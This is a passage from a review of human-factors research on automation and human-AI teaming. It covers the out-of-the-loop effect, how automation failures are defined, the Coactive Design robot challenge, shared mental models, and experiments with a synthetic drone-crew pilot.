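The same year, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the automation had never failed. A valve had stuck, but the procedure system kept working and did not recommend a wrong step. A working system designed to help people manage faults might well improve how they handle one. The experiment also did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine performance and performance when something fails.

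The critics also objected to the measure of awareness. At the end of each scenario, the operators rated how important various plant readings had been, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of experts. An operator can know that the state of a valve matters without knowing whether it is open, so the questionnaire may measure something closer to a mental model of the plant than to awareness of its current state. Jamieson and Skraaning thought this criticism unfair because the critics had accepted operator errors as a measure of awareness. They have a point about consistency, but both measures are doubtful, and the rise in awareness is the weaker half of their case.

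The absence of an effect on performance is more robust than the study's small sample suggests. With eight crews, a comparison of two conditions has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 1.2 standard deviations of the crews' difference scores, so Wickens and colleagues had good reason to doubt the study's power. Jamieson and Skraaning's reply, *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), reanalyzed the data with two more scenarios from the same series of experiments. The reanalysis had a power of .94 and again found no significant effect on response time (p = .78) or task performance (p = .70).

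The more automated the procedures were, the worse the crews rated their cooperation with the system and the more out of the loop they felt. Both trends were clearly significant. Wickens and colleagues think these ratings deserved more weight, while Jamieson and Skraaning reply that the crews may just have disliked an unfamiliar system. The ratings could also be an early warning, since experienced operators who sense that they are losing track of what the system is doing can compensate by checking more often, which would keep their performance up until they became too busy to do so.

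Other nuclear studies have produced mixed results. Tao compared paper, electronic and computer-based emergency procedures and found that more automation was associated with good performance and lower workload but reduced awareness. However, Yang and colleagues had reported in 2012 that people using computerized procedures had the highest awareness. Jamieson and Skraaning also reanalysed an earlier experiment, led by other researchers, and found that automated procedures made routine work more efficient but changed neither awareness nor performance after a failure. The participants were mostly engineers working alone, and the published statistics imply that there were only six.

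### What counts as a failure

The argument about the stuck valve raised the question of what counts as an automation failure, which the experiments had mostly not addressed. If automation fails only when it stops or gives wrong advice, it did not fail on Asiana 214, because the autothrottle did exactly what Boeing designed it to do in HOLD mode. Yet a presentation Wickens gave for NASA includes the Asiana crash among its examples. Sebok and Wickens proposed a broader definition in 2017 that counts any unexpected behaviour of the automation as a failure, but the stuck valve is hard to exclude under that definition.

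Skraaning and Jamieson proposed a middle way in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), which drew fifteen commentaries. They sort failures into three categories. In an elementary failure, the automation itself breaks, for example because of a programming error or a loss of power. In a systemic failure, the automation works as designed, but on bad information or outside the conditions it was designed for, as when a faulty sensor makes it react to something that is not happening. The third category covers breakdowns between person and machine, such as hidden modes, and seems to include Asiana 214.

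Endsley, who otherwise sided with Wickens, agreed with Skraaning and Jamieson that the stuck valve was a fair test, since many real failures resemble it. But she objected that nobody had shown that operators respond differently to the different kinds of failure. Without such evidence, the categories describe engineering, not awareness. Skraaning and Jamieson accept that the evidence is missing and have begun experiments to collect it. In *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024), Mumaw argues that researchers should focus less on what went wrong inside the machine and more on whether the display made it clear to the crew. Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, sees benefits in keeping several definitions.

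Loft, who runs experiments of this kind, pointed out that automation in the laboratory usually fails at random a fixed number of times, so participants can learn how often it fails but not why. In aviation and defence, he has seen operators learn which conditions the automation handles badly and so predict when they will need to step in. This matters for the theory of situation awareness because operators use their mental model of the automation to decide when to look. If he is right, experiments with random failures exaggerate how badly experienced operators handle failures they have learned to expect, and provide little evidence about how they handle surprising ones.

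### At the wheel

Automation in cars has exposed people with no professional training to the out-of-the-loop problem. Adaptive cruise control maintains a set speed and a set distance from the car in front. Partial automation also steers, but the driver must keep watching the road and be ready to take over at any moment, a job Bainbridge thought people do badly.

De Winter and colleagues (2014) reviewed simulator and road studies of cruise control and "highly automated driving", in which the car controls both speed and steering. Across 32 studies, drivers rated their workload at 43.5 percent of the maximum when driving by hand, 38.6 percent with cruise control and 22.7 percent with high automation. Workload fell most when the car also took over the steering.

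Drivers used the spare attention in different ways. In twelve studies that gave them tasks on a screen in the car, they completed 12 percent more of these tasks with cruise control than when driving by hand, and 161 percent more with high automation. Their awareness improved under automation if they were motivated or instructed to watch for things on the road, but got worse if they were busy with something else.

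This pattern would reconcile many of the conflicting results. Automation frees attention, and awareness of the automated task then rises or falls depending on where that attention goes. This would explain why Endsley and Kaber found higher awareness in some conditions. Endsley has also used it to explain the nuclear result, arguing that the crews had nothing else to attend to. Skraaning and Jamieson reject this because their crews were dealing with several developing problems at once. But those problems were all in the plant, whereas a driver using a phone is attending to something unrelated to the road.

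Takeovers show a similar pattern. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies and found that drivers took over faster when they had no handheld device or visual task, when the situation was urgent, and when they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment. The effect of experience suggests that the other results may not apply on the road. Most experiments repeat the failure, so participants expect another after the first, while a driver on the road may go months without one.

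Driving studies also test a narrow range of failures. Kanaan and Donmez (2024) were able to place automation failures from 93 studies in Skraaning and Jamieson's scheme. In 82 of these the car entered an unexpected or hidden mode, 22 involved takeovers that an elementary failure could have caused, and only two included a systemic failure. (Some studies count more than once.)

The March 2018 Tesla crash in Mountain View, California, is an example of an operator neglecting to monitor the automation. The car's partial automation steered it out of its lane into the area between the highway and an exit ramp, where it hit a barrier and the driver died. The NTSB attributed the steering to the system's limitations rather than a broken part. The driver did not respond, probably because they were distracted by a mobile phone game and relied too much on the automation. A display of the automation's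 state could have helped only if the driver had been looking at it.

### What holds outside the laboratory

The prediction best supported by evidence from real work is that trained people lose track of what automation is doing, or never understood it, and that this can be dangerous. Gawron (2019) documented 26 aircraft accidents and incidents related to automation. Endsley classed 58 percent of them as problems of awareness or being out of the loop, and 27 percent as confusion about the automation. Some of these classifications may be circular. Asiana 214 is stronger evidence because investigators could ask the surviving pilots what they had expected the autothrottle to do.

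However, a list of accidents cannot show that awareness falls as automation increases, because it leaves out the flights on which the automation worked or the crew caught the problem. Endsley argues that the lumberjack effect is probabilistic, so a few experiments that fail to find it do not refute it. That is fair, but researchers then need to state how large an effect they expect in complex work, or no result could count against their claim. The original model makes the claim even harder to test, because one version of its curves allows the harm from automation to stay flat until the degree of automation is quite high.

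There is better evidence that professionals follow automation that gives wrong advice. Sarter and Schroeder (2001) had commercial pilots deal with aircraft icing in a simulator. Some had a display that showed where the ice was, and others had one that told them what to do. Both groups did better than unaided pilots when the information was right and worse when it was wrong, but wrong information harmed performance more in the group given recommendations. This result supports, in experts, the boundary between automation that analyses information and automation that chooses an action. The meta-analysis's average for performance after a breakdown does not reflect this effect, because it covered only cases in which the automation stopped completely.

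Contrary to an earlier claim, an operator's awareness does not reliably fall with each added degree of automation. The decline was barely statistically significant across experiments done mostly with students. In the few experiments with professionals, awareness stayed the same or, by a disputed measure, rose. Awareness seems to depend more on whether the operator has a reason to keep thinking about the task and on what else competes for their attention.

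It is also uncertain whether lost awareness causes slow takeovers. Sethumadhavan (2009), with simulated air traffic control, and Clark and colleagues (2017), with driving, found that people who were more aware when the automation failed took over faster, but better operators may be both more aware and quicker. To test whether awareness itself makes the difference, an experiment would have to restore it just before the failure, without giving the operator any practice, and see whether the takeover improved. Bainbridge's plant operators restored their own awareness in a similar way by coming in half an hour early.

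## Frameworks that treat the machine as a team member

Bainbridge's operators had to keep track of both the plant and the automation that ran it, but nobody expected the automation to keep track of them. Early proposals for making automation a better partner kept this arrangement. In *How to make automated systems team players*, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) named two characteristics that designers should build in from the start. Observability lets users see what an automated agent is doing and what it will do next. Directability lets them easily redirect it when they see a need to intervene. Both concern what the person knows and can do, and neither requires the machine to be aware of the person.

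Two years later, Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004), in *Ten challenges for making automation a team player in joint human-agent activity*, argued that the machine must also keep track of the person. They started from human teamwork, in which people who coordinate a long series of actions enter into a "Basic Compact", an often unspoken agreement to pursue the joint work, clear up misunderstandings and give notice before dropping out. For example, a driver rushing someone to hospital may turn on the emergency blinkers to warn other drivers not to count on normal behaviour. The partners must also be able to predict and redirect one another, and they must maintain common ground, meaning their shared relevant knowledge, beliefs and assumptions.

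Klein and colleagues observed a problem of common ground at an army exercise. A critical event appeared on a large display that everyone could see, but the brigade commander could not tell whether one member of his staff had noticed it, so he called that person to check. If the staff member had noticed, the two already had shared situation awareness as Endsley and Jones define it, because both knew about the event. But the commander did not yet know that they both knew. The National Academies treat shared situation awareness and common ground as the same thing, and prefer the first term because it has better measures. The commander's call suggests that those measures miss whether team members know that their knowledge is shared.

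Several of the ten challenges still concern what people can learn about the machine and do with it. For example, it must be predictable and directable, and it must make its status and intentions obvious. Others require the machine to have knowledge about people, because it must interpret their signals, model their intentions, negotiate goals with them and help manage their attention.

These two groups of requirements are hard to separate. When ice on a wing makes the lift uneven, automation can compensate without the crew noticing, until it is close to its limit and the crew have to take over unprepared. The usual remedy is an alarm that sounds at a fixed threshold. Klein and colleagues expected such alarms to come too early or too late, because the right moment depends on the context. A human colleague would consider how busy the crew were and what they had already noticed. A machine therefore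 needs some model of the people it is informing to reveal its status at the right moment.

Klein and colleagues doubted that machines could meet all these requirements. In 2004 they saw no existing or forthcoming automation that could fully enter into a Basic Compact, and they thought future agents might be team members in the way a young child or novice can be. They also noted that two of their requirements conflict, because an agent that adapts to its operator becomes harder for the operator to predict. People also often work out what a colleague is thinking by asking what they would think themselves, which usually fails with a machine.

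### Designing for interdependence

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, turned these principles into a procedure for engineers. They begin with interdependence, which they define as the complementary relationships that partners rely on to manage dependencies in joint work. Some dependencies are "hard", as when a robot cannot open a door and somebody else has to. Others are "soft", as when a colleague says "Watch your step" to someone who might have managed anyway. The altitude callouts at Birmingham were soft because the captain had his own altimeter. Johnson and colleagues think that great teams often differ from good ones in how well they handle soft dependencies.

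Each dependency a designer decides to support creates three kinds of requirements. Observability means that each partner can see the relevant parts of the other's status and knowledge of the team, task and environment. Predictability means that each partner's actions are regular enough for the other to rely on when planning. Directability means that each can influence what the other does through orders, suggestions or warnings. All three apply in both directions, so the robot must also be able to observe, predict and direct the person.

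Observability corresponds roughly to situation awareness, because people need to be able to observe a partner's status to be aware of it. Predictability corresponds roughly to mental models, because people use their mental model of a partner to predict its behaviour. Directability has no counterpart in either of these older ideas, since an operator could understand a machine perfectly, know exactly what it was doing and still be unable to stop it.

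Johnson and colleagues were part of a team that used the method in the 2013 DARPA Virtual Robotics Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency. Each team controlled a simulated humanoid robot over a network with a delay of at least half a second. One of the three tasks was to pick up a hose, attach it to a spigot and turn a valve. The designers broke the hose pickup into steps and assessed how well the robot and the operator could each do a step or help the other do it. The table shows four simplified entries from their analysis.

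| Step | Robot | Operator | Design decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise the hose | Cannot | Can, easily, from the video | Operator marks its position for the robot |
| Carry out the footsteps | Can | Can add little, because of the delay | Robot does it alone, so its walking must be reliable |
| Position the hand | Can, but not reliably | Can, but not reliably | Support both, and let each help the other |
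| Check the grasp | Cannot | Can, with a suitable view | Operator checks before the robot continues |

The requirements follow from the decisions. To position the hand, the operator has to see where it is in relation to the hose. The hand hid the hose from the robot's camera, so the designers built a three-dimensional model of the scene that the operator could view from any side. The operator also has to know whether the arm can reach a position before ordering it there. The interface therefore displayed a virtual arm, green for positions the real arm could reach and red for those it could not. To move the real arm, the operator dragged the virtual one.

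The analysis also helps to explain a failure. At one stage the designers recorded a successful grasp as a script and had the robot replay it without stopping, but it failed repeatedly. The robot could not check its own grasp, and replaying the script without stopping gave the operator no chance to check it. The designers then let the operator step through the script and see each action in advance, but any error still meant starting again. In the final version the operator could also change, repeat or skip a step. During the five hose runs of the contest the robot used 50 scripts, half of them without any intervention. Eight scripts failed, and the team recovered each time.

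The team won with 52 out of 60 points, while the runner-up scored 39. This is encouraging, but the contest didn't isolate the effect of the design method. The winners may also have had better engineers or a better walking algorithm, and Johnson and colleagues concede that a creative designer could have thought of the same features without their method. The details of the runs are better evidence for the method. The operator used the virtual arm for 99 percent of arm commands and controlled individual joints for the remaining 1 percent, yet without that 1 percent the team would have failed three of the five hose runs. A designer who supported only the usual way of doing the job would have left out individual joint control.

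Coactive Design also suggests how much team members need to have in common, a question that the theory of shared mental models left open. Johnson and colleagues propose that the relationships between partners determine what belongs in their common ground. The operator and the robot both used the position of the hose, so both needed it. The operator's work did not depend on how the robot kept its balance from moment to moment, so the robot did not have to share that information.

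### What a person and a program can share

The ratings Lim and Klein collected from soldiers are useful, to the extent that they are, because a soldier's ratings and actions presumably draw on the same knowledge. A program that follows explicit rules contains nothing that corresponds to a rating of 6 for "Team members trust each other". An engineer could devise several formulas to turn the numbers in a neural network into ratings, but different formulas would give different degrees of similarity to the operator's ratings, and nothing would show which was right. An engineer could also store a table of ratings that match the operator's, which would make the similarity perfect without changing how the program behaves.

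*Shared mental models* (Jonker, van Riemsdijk and Vermeulen, 2011) defines sharing in a way that applies equally to people and software. According to *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams*, the definition is based on which questions two models can both answer and how far their answers agree. The answers can come from a brain, a database or a neural network, provided that someone can test whether two answers are equivalent.

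Suppose the controller from the earlier example now has a program that detects conflicts, proposes an instruction and eventually sends it to the pilot by itself. A researcher asks both the controller and the program five questions.

| Question (all answers invented) | Controller | Program |
|---|---|---|
| How far apart must two aircraft at the same height stay? | 5 miles | 5 miles |
| Who gives instructions in an emergency? | The controller | The controller |
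| When does the program send an instruction? | After the controller agrees | After 30 seconds without an objection |
| What does the program assume about a climbing aircraft? | It will stop at its cleared height | It will keep climbing |
| Which task does the controller drop first when busy? | Calls to neighbouring sectors | No answer |

The controller and the program agree on two of the five questions, a similarity of .40. If the researcher leaves out the question the program cannot answer, the similarity rises to 2/4 = .50. Adding ten questions about separation rules on which they also agree would raise it to 12/15 = .80, but the controller would be just as surprised when the program sends its first instruction. The choice of questions affects measures of human teams too, but here the disagreements also differ in kind. The program sends its instruction after 30 seconds, so the controller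 is wrong about that, and a compromise between the two answers would make no sense.

*The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* concludes that accuracy matters more than similarity wherever a machine's behaviour is fixed, because there is then a correct set of expectations for the person to learn. Jonker and colleagues argued that sharing should be measured by similarity alone, because accuracy can be assessed without comparing teammates.

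The last row of the table shows a different gap. Most programs contain something that can pass for a model of the task, but nothing that represents their users. Scheutz, DeLoach and Adams tried to fill this gap in 2017 with a framework that the same review describes as detailed but not yet implemented. It stores statements about each member of the team, including what they can do, what they can perceive, what they believe, which goals and plans they have adopted, what their roles oblige them to do, and how tired or overloaded they are. Rules then update the statements. One of them, with *g* standing for a goal, is

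PROPOSES(A₁, A₂, *g*) and ACCEPTS(A₂, A₁, *g*) → BELIEVES(A₁, GOAL(A₂, *g*)) and BELIEVES(A₂, GOAL(A₂, *g*)).

Under one rule, if an agent proposes a goal to another and the second accepts it, both believe that the second has that goal. Another rule has every agent believe what a teammate tells it, on the assumption that team members tell the truth.

Scheutz and colleagues illustrate the benefits with an imagined emergency in which a biological agent contaminates a stadium holding 50,000 people. A robot finds a victim who needs treatment it cannot give. Without a model of the team, the robot calls a paramedic, who has to ask whether it has the supplies and then send it to find some. The paramedic waits while the robot contacts other robots one by one. With a team model, the robot already has a record of who is carrying supplies, that the treatment takes about ten minutes, and that heat and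 protective clothing are tiring the paramedic. It arranges for another robot to bring the supplies before asking the paramedic to come. Scheutz and colleagues wrote both versions, so the comparison explains the idea but does not test it.

Robots can literally share such a model. When the records of two robots conflict, the software can keep the more recent entry and copy it to both. It cannot update a paramedic's knowledge this way. If a paramedic mishears a request and says "OK", the rule above leads the robot to believe that the paramedic has a goal he or she does not have. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* criticizes the framework for having no way to check the robot's picture of a person against what the person actually knows. A model that Scheutz and colleagues call shared may therefore exist only in the robot.

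The same criticism applies to *Toward Genuine Robot Teammates*, in which Gervits, Thurston and colleagues built a version of the framework and tried it with people in a simulation. Their version connected the robots to one another, and they did not measure the mental models of the people who worked with the robots.

### Who has to model whom

*The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* proposes a conceptual model of the simplest case, one person and one AI system. Each has a model of the task and a model of the team, four models in all. These models draw on prior knowledge, the task, the teammate, and the researcher or designer. Including the designer is unusual, since theories of human teams do not normally count the trainer as part of the system. But a designer may determine everything an AI system contains, while a trainer can only influence what a pilot knows. If the person and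 the system disagree, the designer can change either the person's training or the system's program.

The model predicts that the two sets of expectations will converge as the partners work together, and that coordination will improve as a result. If the machine cannot learn, however, only the person's expectations can change. In 2022, the review found no study that showed a quantitative link between a shared human-AI model and performance, and none that measured both partners. Experiments since then have begun to address the question.

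The National Academies started from situation awareness instead. They argue that people and AI systems each need an up-to-date picture of the task, their teammates and themselves. A person who notices they are tired can hand over work, and an AI system that tracks its own performance can warn that it is nearing its limits. The National Academies call this tracking "AI self-awareness" and add that the term does not imply consciousness.

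This gives six kinds of knowledge. The committee does not assign a measure to each, but some measures could come from the methods already described or simple extensions of them.

| Who models what | A possible measure | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Person models the task | SAGAT questions for the current state; ratings of related concepts for lasting knowledge | The two measure different things |
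| Person models the AI system | Ask the person to predict its next action, then compare with what it does | The answers go out of date if the system learns |
| Person models himself or herself | Compare confidence with correct answers, as in QUASA | People may misjudge their own fatigue or skill |
| AI system models the task | Compare its stored values and forecasts with the simulator | A correct value may come straight from a sensor |
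| AI system models the person | Compare its estimates with the person's own answers and actions | Researchers also have to infer what the person knows |
| AI system models itself | Compare its stated confidence with how often it is right | It may do well only on familiar cases |

The committee also thinks that partners' models of themselves and of each other may need to match. In terms of the table, the person's model of the AI system should agree with the system's model of itself, and the system's model of the person should agree with the person's self-model. Agreement is not enough here either. If an operator and an AI system both overestimate how well the system works in fog, their models match, but the operator will not take over in time. Both models have to be judged against the system's actual record in fog.

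Every row below the first needs a new baseline, and the hardest is the row in which the AI system models the person. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* warns of a confusion here like the one between mental models and situation awareness. When a system estimates an operator's workload from lapses in a minor side task, the estimate describes the operator's workload at that moment. The system's model of the operator is the set of rules it used to make the estimate, so a researcher who checks only the estimate has not examined the model.

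Other frameworks divide the subject differently. In a 2023 article, Endsley, who chaired the National Academies committee, distinguished between awareness of the task, of the agents and of the teamwork between them. This is close to the old division between taskwork and teamwork, with the machine's own state added as a separate category. *Agent Teaming Situation Awareness*, which Gao and colleagues proposed the same year, uses one cycle to describe the person, the AI system and the whole team. Existing knowledge guides what each looks for, and what each finds changes that knowledge. The cycle treats knowledge and the process of acquiring it together, as Smith and Hancock had wanted. If this account is right, scores taken at a single moment will miss part of what makes a human-AI team work. *Towards Sustainable Human-Agent Teams* (Prada, Homan and van Kleef, 2024) adds the organisation around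 the team as a separate level, and argues that people must be able to fit agents into their existing mental models of teamwork.

None of these frameworks makes a prediction as definite as the lumberjack effect. In the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models*, the committee found that no one had yet turned such descriptions into computational models or worked out how much each factor matters. The committee's own clearest prediction is that human-AI teams will do better than people or AI systems alone only if the people can understand and predict the system, trust it appropriately, make accurate decisions with its input, and control it in time. All four conditions concern what the person can do. The committee lists whether it also helps for an AI system to be aware of the person as an open question.

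### Teammate or tool

Some researchers think it is a mistake to compare machines to human teammates. Groom and Nass argued in 2007 that robots lack humanlike mental models and a sense of self, and that people may therefore find them untrustworthy and reject them as teammates. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist who studies how people use software, objects to the teammate metaphor. As the National Academies quote him, he asks whether designers can deliver a perfect teammate "or will users be misled, deceived, and disappointed?" He would rather they built "supertools", "tele-bots" and "active appliances", names that make clear that the machine serves people's goals and people remain in control.

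Klein and colleagues' own warnings give this objection some force. If people understand colleagues partly by imagining themselves in their place, calling a machine a colleague invites them to do the same with the machine, which does not work. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* also cites some evidence that presentation affects expectations. In a study by Hanna and Richards, giving an agent a humanlike virtual body led users to expect humanlike behaviour from it.

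The committee accepts that the critics have a point and that the AI systems of its time fell well short of being good teammates. But it defines a team by how the work fits together, which requires neither human likeness nor equal authority. A soldier depends on a helmet and a map, but they are not teammates because neither has a role of its own or adjusts to what the soldier does. After an apartment building collapsed in Surfside, Florida, in 2021, rescuers worked with search dogs and drones, and the dogs did not need to search the way a person would. The committee also notes that the need for coordination grows as machines become more capable. Johnson and Vera (2019) make a similar argument from the engineering side. They consider a lack of "teaming intelligence" one of the most prominent gaps in intelligent systems. The committee quotes them as defining this term as the knowledge, skills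 and strategies for managing interdependence.

This answers Shneiderman's concern about control, since a team can have a human commander. It only partly answers Groom and Nass. The dogs show that a teammate need not think like a person, but a handler can spend years getting to know a dog, whereas an update can change a machine's behavior overnight. Whether people can predict a particular machine and trust it appropriately has to be tested, even if its designers call it a teammate.

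The two sides would often build much the same system. Shneiderman's tools would also have to be observable, predictable and directable for people to stay in control of them. The designs differ when the machine acts on a model of its user. Suppose the controller has not looked at jet A since it began to climb. A tool would show the conflict on the screen and wait. A teammate in Klein and colleagues' sense would infer from the controller's gaze that he or she had missed the climb, and interrupt. The interruption may prevent a collision if the inference is right, but it distracts the controller at a bad moment if he or she saw the climb and has already planned a turn.

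An experiment could test the two parts of this dispute separately. Some controllers would use the system that infers what they have missed, and others would use the one that only displays conflicts. Researchers would describe the system as a teammate to half of each group and as a tool to the other half. They could then compare the two systems to see whether a model of the user helps, and the two descriptions to see whether Shneiderman is right that the word "teammate" misleads.

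## Experiments with artificial agents in the team

Researchers at Arizona State University and the US Air Force Research Laboratory spent years building a program that could take one of the three roles in a simulated drone crew. *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) describes how it worked with two human crewmates. The program is outdated by 2026 standards, since it followed a fixed set of rules and handled English poorly. But the researchers also tried a novice and an expert in the same role, so the experiment can show what a crew gains or loses when one member is a machine.

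### A program as the pilot

The crew has 40 minutes to photograph a series of targets. The navigator plans the route, the pilot controls the drone's heading, speed and altitude, and the photographer sets the camera and takes the pictures. For each target, the navigator should first tell the pilot where to go and what restrictions apply. The pilot and the photographer should then agree on an altitude and speed, and the photographer should finally tell the other two whether the picture is good. They communicate by text chat. In an earlier experiment with human crews, recipients took 10.5 seconds on average to open a message, so a crew member who asks for something only when it is needed will often get it late.

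The program was written in ACT-R, a framework for simulating human memory, perception and problem solving. It had about 2,400 rules, a vocabulary of 58,000 words and a component that tracked the current situation. It contained information about its own job and what it needed from the others, but very little about their jobs. It also handled varied phrasing poorly, so the researchers gave its crewmates a template for writing to it.

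Thirty crews flew five missions each. Ten had the program as their pilot. Another ten had a novice pilot, recruited in the same way as the navigator and the photographer. The last ten had an experimenter, who knew the task well and followed a script for requesting and passing on information at the right moments.

| Average result | Program as pilot | Novice as pilot | Experimenter as pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
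| Team score, out of 1,000 | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Pilot's own score, out of 1,000 | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Efficiency at each target, out of 1,000 | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Observers' rating of coordination, 1 to 5 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| Status updates to crewmates | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |

McNeese, Demir and colleagues (2018) conclude in the journal version, *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate*, that crews with the program performed as well over a mission as crews with a novice pilot, but processed targets less efficiently. The claim of equal performance rests on a non-significant difference of 44 points in the program's favour (p = .178). The published figures imply a 95 percent confidence interval from about 22 points worse to 110 points better with the program, so a large deficit is unlikely but a small one is possible.

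The researchers also replaced the scores from four of the program's fifty missions with statistical estimates, because in those missions it stopped interacting with its crewmates even when they sent well-formed messages on time. The comparison is therefore a fair test of how well a crew does while the program works, but weaker evidence of how well a crew would do with such a program in service, where the times when a machine stops responding matter most.

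As Cooke and colleagues had predicted, the program did better by itself than in a team with people. In 120 trial runs with simple programs in the other two roles, it scored 889 as a pilot, well above the human average. With people in those roles, its score fell to 608. Its scores also varied about three times as much as those of the novice pilots, so some missions must have gone very badly.

### Waiting to be asked

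Researchers on this task distinguish pushing information (offering it before anyone asks) from pulling it (asking for it). According to the theory of shared mental models, good crews should push information. The program seldom anticipated its teammates' needs in time.

Its human crewmates changed their behaviour as well. In crews with a novice pilot, members asked about one another's status 14.2 times in the first mission and 7.4 times in the last. With the experimenter as pilot, the number fell from 17.9 to 12.7. People apparently learned to offer information unasked, so their colleagues needed to ask for it less often. In crews with the program, the number barely changed, from 5.5 to 5.8, and these crews sent the fewest status updates.

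Cooke and colleagues describe the crews with the program as pulling more information than they pushed. The published counts only partly support this, because these crews also asked about status less often than the others. It is clearer that their way of communicating did not develop. The researchers later described this as entrainment, in which one member's communication habits change those of the rest. If a pilot never volunteers anything, the navigator and the photographer may stop doing so too. The template for writing to the program may also have discouraged remarks that did not fit the template.

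In the crews with an experimenter as pilot, the same influence worked in the other direction. Their navigators and photographers were as new to the task as those in the other crews, yet these were the only crews whose team scores improved over the missions. The script may explain much of this improvement, and a designer could build something like it into a program that has no model of its crewmates. But the experimenter was also the best pilot, and better flying makes everyone's work easier. Researchers could separate the two effects by giving the script to novice pilots and seeing how much of the advantage remains.

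### Awareness measured by what the crew does

The experimenters measured team situation awareness by introducing "roadblocks", such as a new target mid-mission, and recording whether the crew dealt with them. *Team Coordination of Team Situation Awareness in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Demir, McNeese and colleagues, 2019) defines a team as aware if it gets the right information from the right person in time to overcome an unexpected event, and this measure fits that definition. The odds of overcoming a roadblock were about four times as high for crews with an experimenter as for crews with a novice, and about seven times as high as for crews with the program. The difference between crews with the program and crews with a novice was not significant.

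Each roadblock appeared only when the drone reached a certain point in the mission, so slower crews met fewer of them. A more basic problem with the measure is that photographing an unexpected target is part of the crew's job, so a crew that fails to do so has performed badly, whatever its members knew. If researchers then use that failure to explain the crew's poor performance, Flach's objection to circular explanations applies.

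Roadblocks can also fail to disrupt the team. In an earlier experiment with human crews, the researchers temporarily cut one of the chat links. The crews were so used to waiting for replies that they didn't notice most of these breakdowns, so the researchers dropped the measure.

Unlike SAGAT, scoring what the crew does doesn't require anyone to decide what it would mean for the program to answer questions about the situation. But the two kinds of measure may disagree. *Team Situation Awareness in Next Generation Combat Vehicle* (Kim, 2021) used both with 22 teams, each with three people and two remote vehicles. Some teams received detailed lists of who should do what, while others received a brief outline and had to settle the details by talking. Kim expected the talking to improve awareness, but the teams with detailed lists scored better on coordinating artillery calls, and the two groups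 did not differ in their handling of unexpected events or on SAGAT. A single difference among several comparisons may be due to chance. If it is real, the teams with detailed lists coordinated better without their members knowing more about the situation.

### Interaction instead of shared knowledge

Cooke and three colleagues set out the theory of interactive team cognition in 2013, based largely on experiments with human drone crews. According to the theory, a team's cognition lies in its members' interaction rather than in the knowledge they share. *Team Cognition as Interaction* (Cooke, 2015) describes team cognition as an activity that depends on its context and that researchers need to measure at the team level. Averaging what the members know, as most studies of shared mental models do, would not capture this activity.

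Both theories predict that good crews will volunteer information, so observing this does not favor either theory. Their predictions differ for two crews whose members know the same things but communicate differently. If performance depends on how similar and accurate the members' mental models are, the crews should do about equally well. Interactive team cognition predicts that the crew with the better pattern of interaction will perform better.

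Training offers another test. Cross-training is the obvious way to build shared knowledge. One way to improve interaction is perturbation training, which disrupts the crew's usual way of coordinating so that members have to find other ways. Kim describes an experiment by Gorman, Cooke and Amazeen (2010) that compared the two with procedural training, in which crews learn to follow the same procedure every time. Crews with perturbation training did best when conditions changed, and those with procedural training adapted worst.

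This result favours interactive team cognition, at least for crews that have to adapt. However, it has the same weakness as other training experiments, because practice with disruptions also teaches people about the task and how their colleagues react to trouble. That knowledge could form part of a shared mental model, so shared mental models could also explain the result.

The newer theory and its measure transfer easily to human-AI teams, because researchers can analyze a log of messages in the same way whether a person or a program sent them. They do not need to find anything in the program that corresponds to a soldier's ratings of trust. The theory is less useful for explaining how a member knows when to send a message. The drone study avoided this problem because somebody who understood all three jobs had already worked out the timing for the experimenter's script.

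The theory also risks being true by definition. Good photographs in this task require the navigator, the pilot and the photographer to exchange certain facts, so crews that exchange them well will almost inevitably do better. The theory is easier to test when it includes claims about how a crew's coordination changes over time.

### Rigid, unstable and in between

*Team coordination dynamics* (Gorman, Amazeen and Cooke, 2010) presents a measure of momentary changes in coordination as an alternative to the more static picture offered by shared mental models. In the drone task, the coordination score for one target is

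κ = (F − I) / (F − N),

where I is the time at which the navigator gives the information, N the time at which the pilot and the photographer negotiate, and F the time at which the photographer gives feedback.

If the information arrives at 0 seconds, the negotiation takes place at 40 and the feedback comes at 60, the score is 60/20 = 3. If the pilot and the photographer instead negotiate at 0 seconds, the information arrives at 20 and the feedback still comes at 60, the score is 40/60 = .67. A score above 1 means that the steps came in the right order. The score does not measure speed, because a crew that takes twice as long over every step gets the same score. A higher score is not necessarily better. Researchers are mainly interested in how the score varies from one target to the next, which shows how stable the crew's coordination is.

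A second method uses only the timing of messages, not their content. For each minute of the mission, the researchers note which of the three members sent a message. If the pilot and the photographer but not the navigator sent messages in minute 5, and the same happens in minute 20, this is a recurrence. If minutes 6 and 7 also match minutes 21 and 22, the crew has repeated a sequence. Determinism is the percentage of recurrences that belong to such sequences. In three sample crews from the experiment, it was 52 percent with the program as pilot, 47 percent with the experimenter and 34 percent with a novice.

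*Team coordination and effectiveness in human autonomy teaming* (2019) reports that, over the experiment as a whole, crews with the program were rigid, crews with a novice were unstable, and crews with an experimenter were in between. The crews in between were "metastable", meaning they had regular patterns but could leave them when something changed. Performance and team situation awareness were best at this middle level of stability.

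The idea that moderately stable crews perform best is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. In the sample crew with the program, many of the repeated patterns came from periods when nobody wrote anything. Silence is very predictable, so a crew may be rated "rigid" partly because its members volunteer little. The experimenter's crews, which were in the middle of the scale, also had the most skilled pilot, so the best results would have appeared there even if stability made no difference. The evidence would be stronger if moderately stable crews also did best among crews with the same kind of pilot.

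The finding also does not count against shared mental models. Metastable means roughly that a crew follows a routine while things go as expected and departs from it when they do not. A crew whose members understand the task and one another well should behave this way.

### People who play the machine

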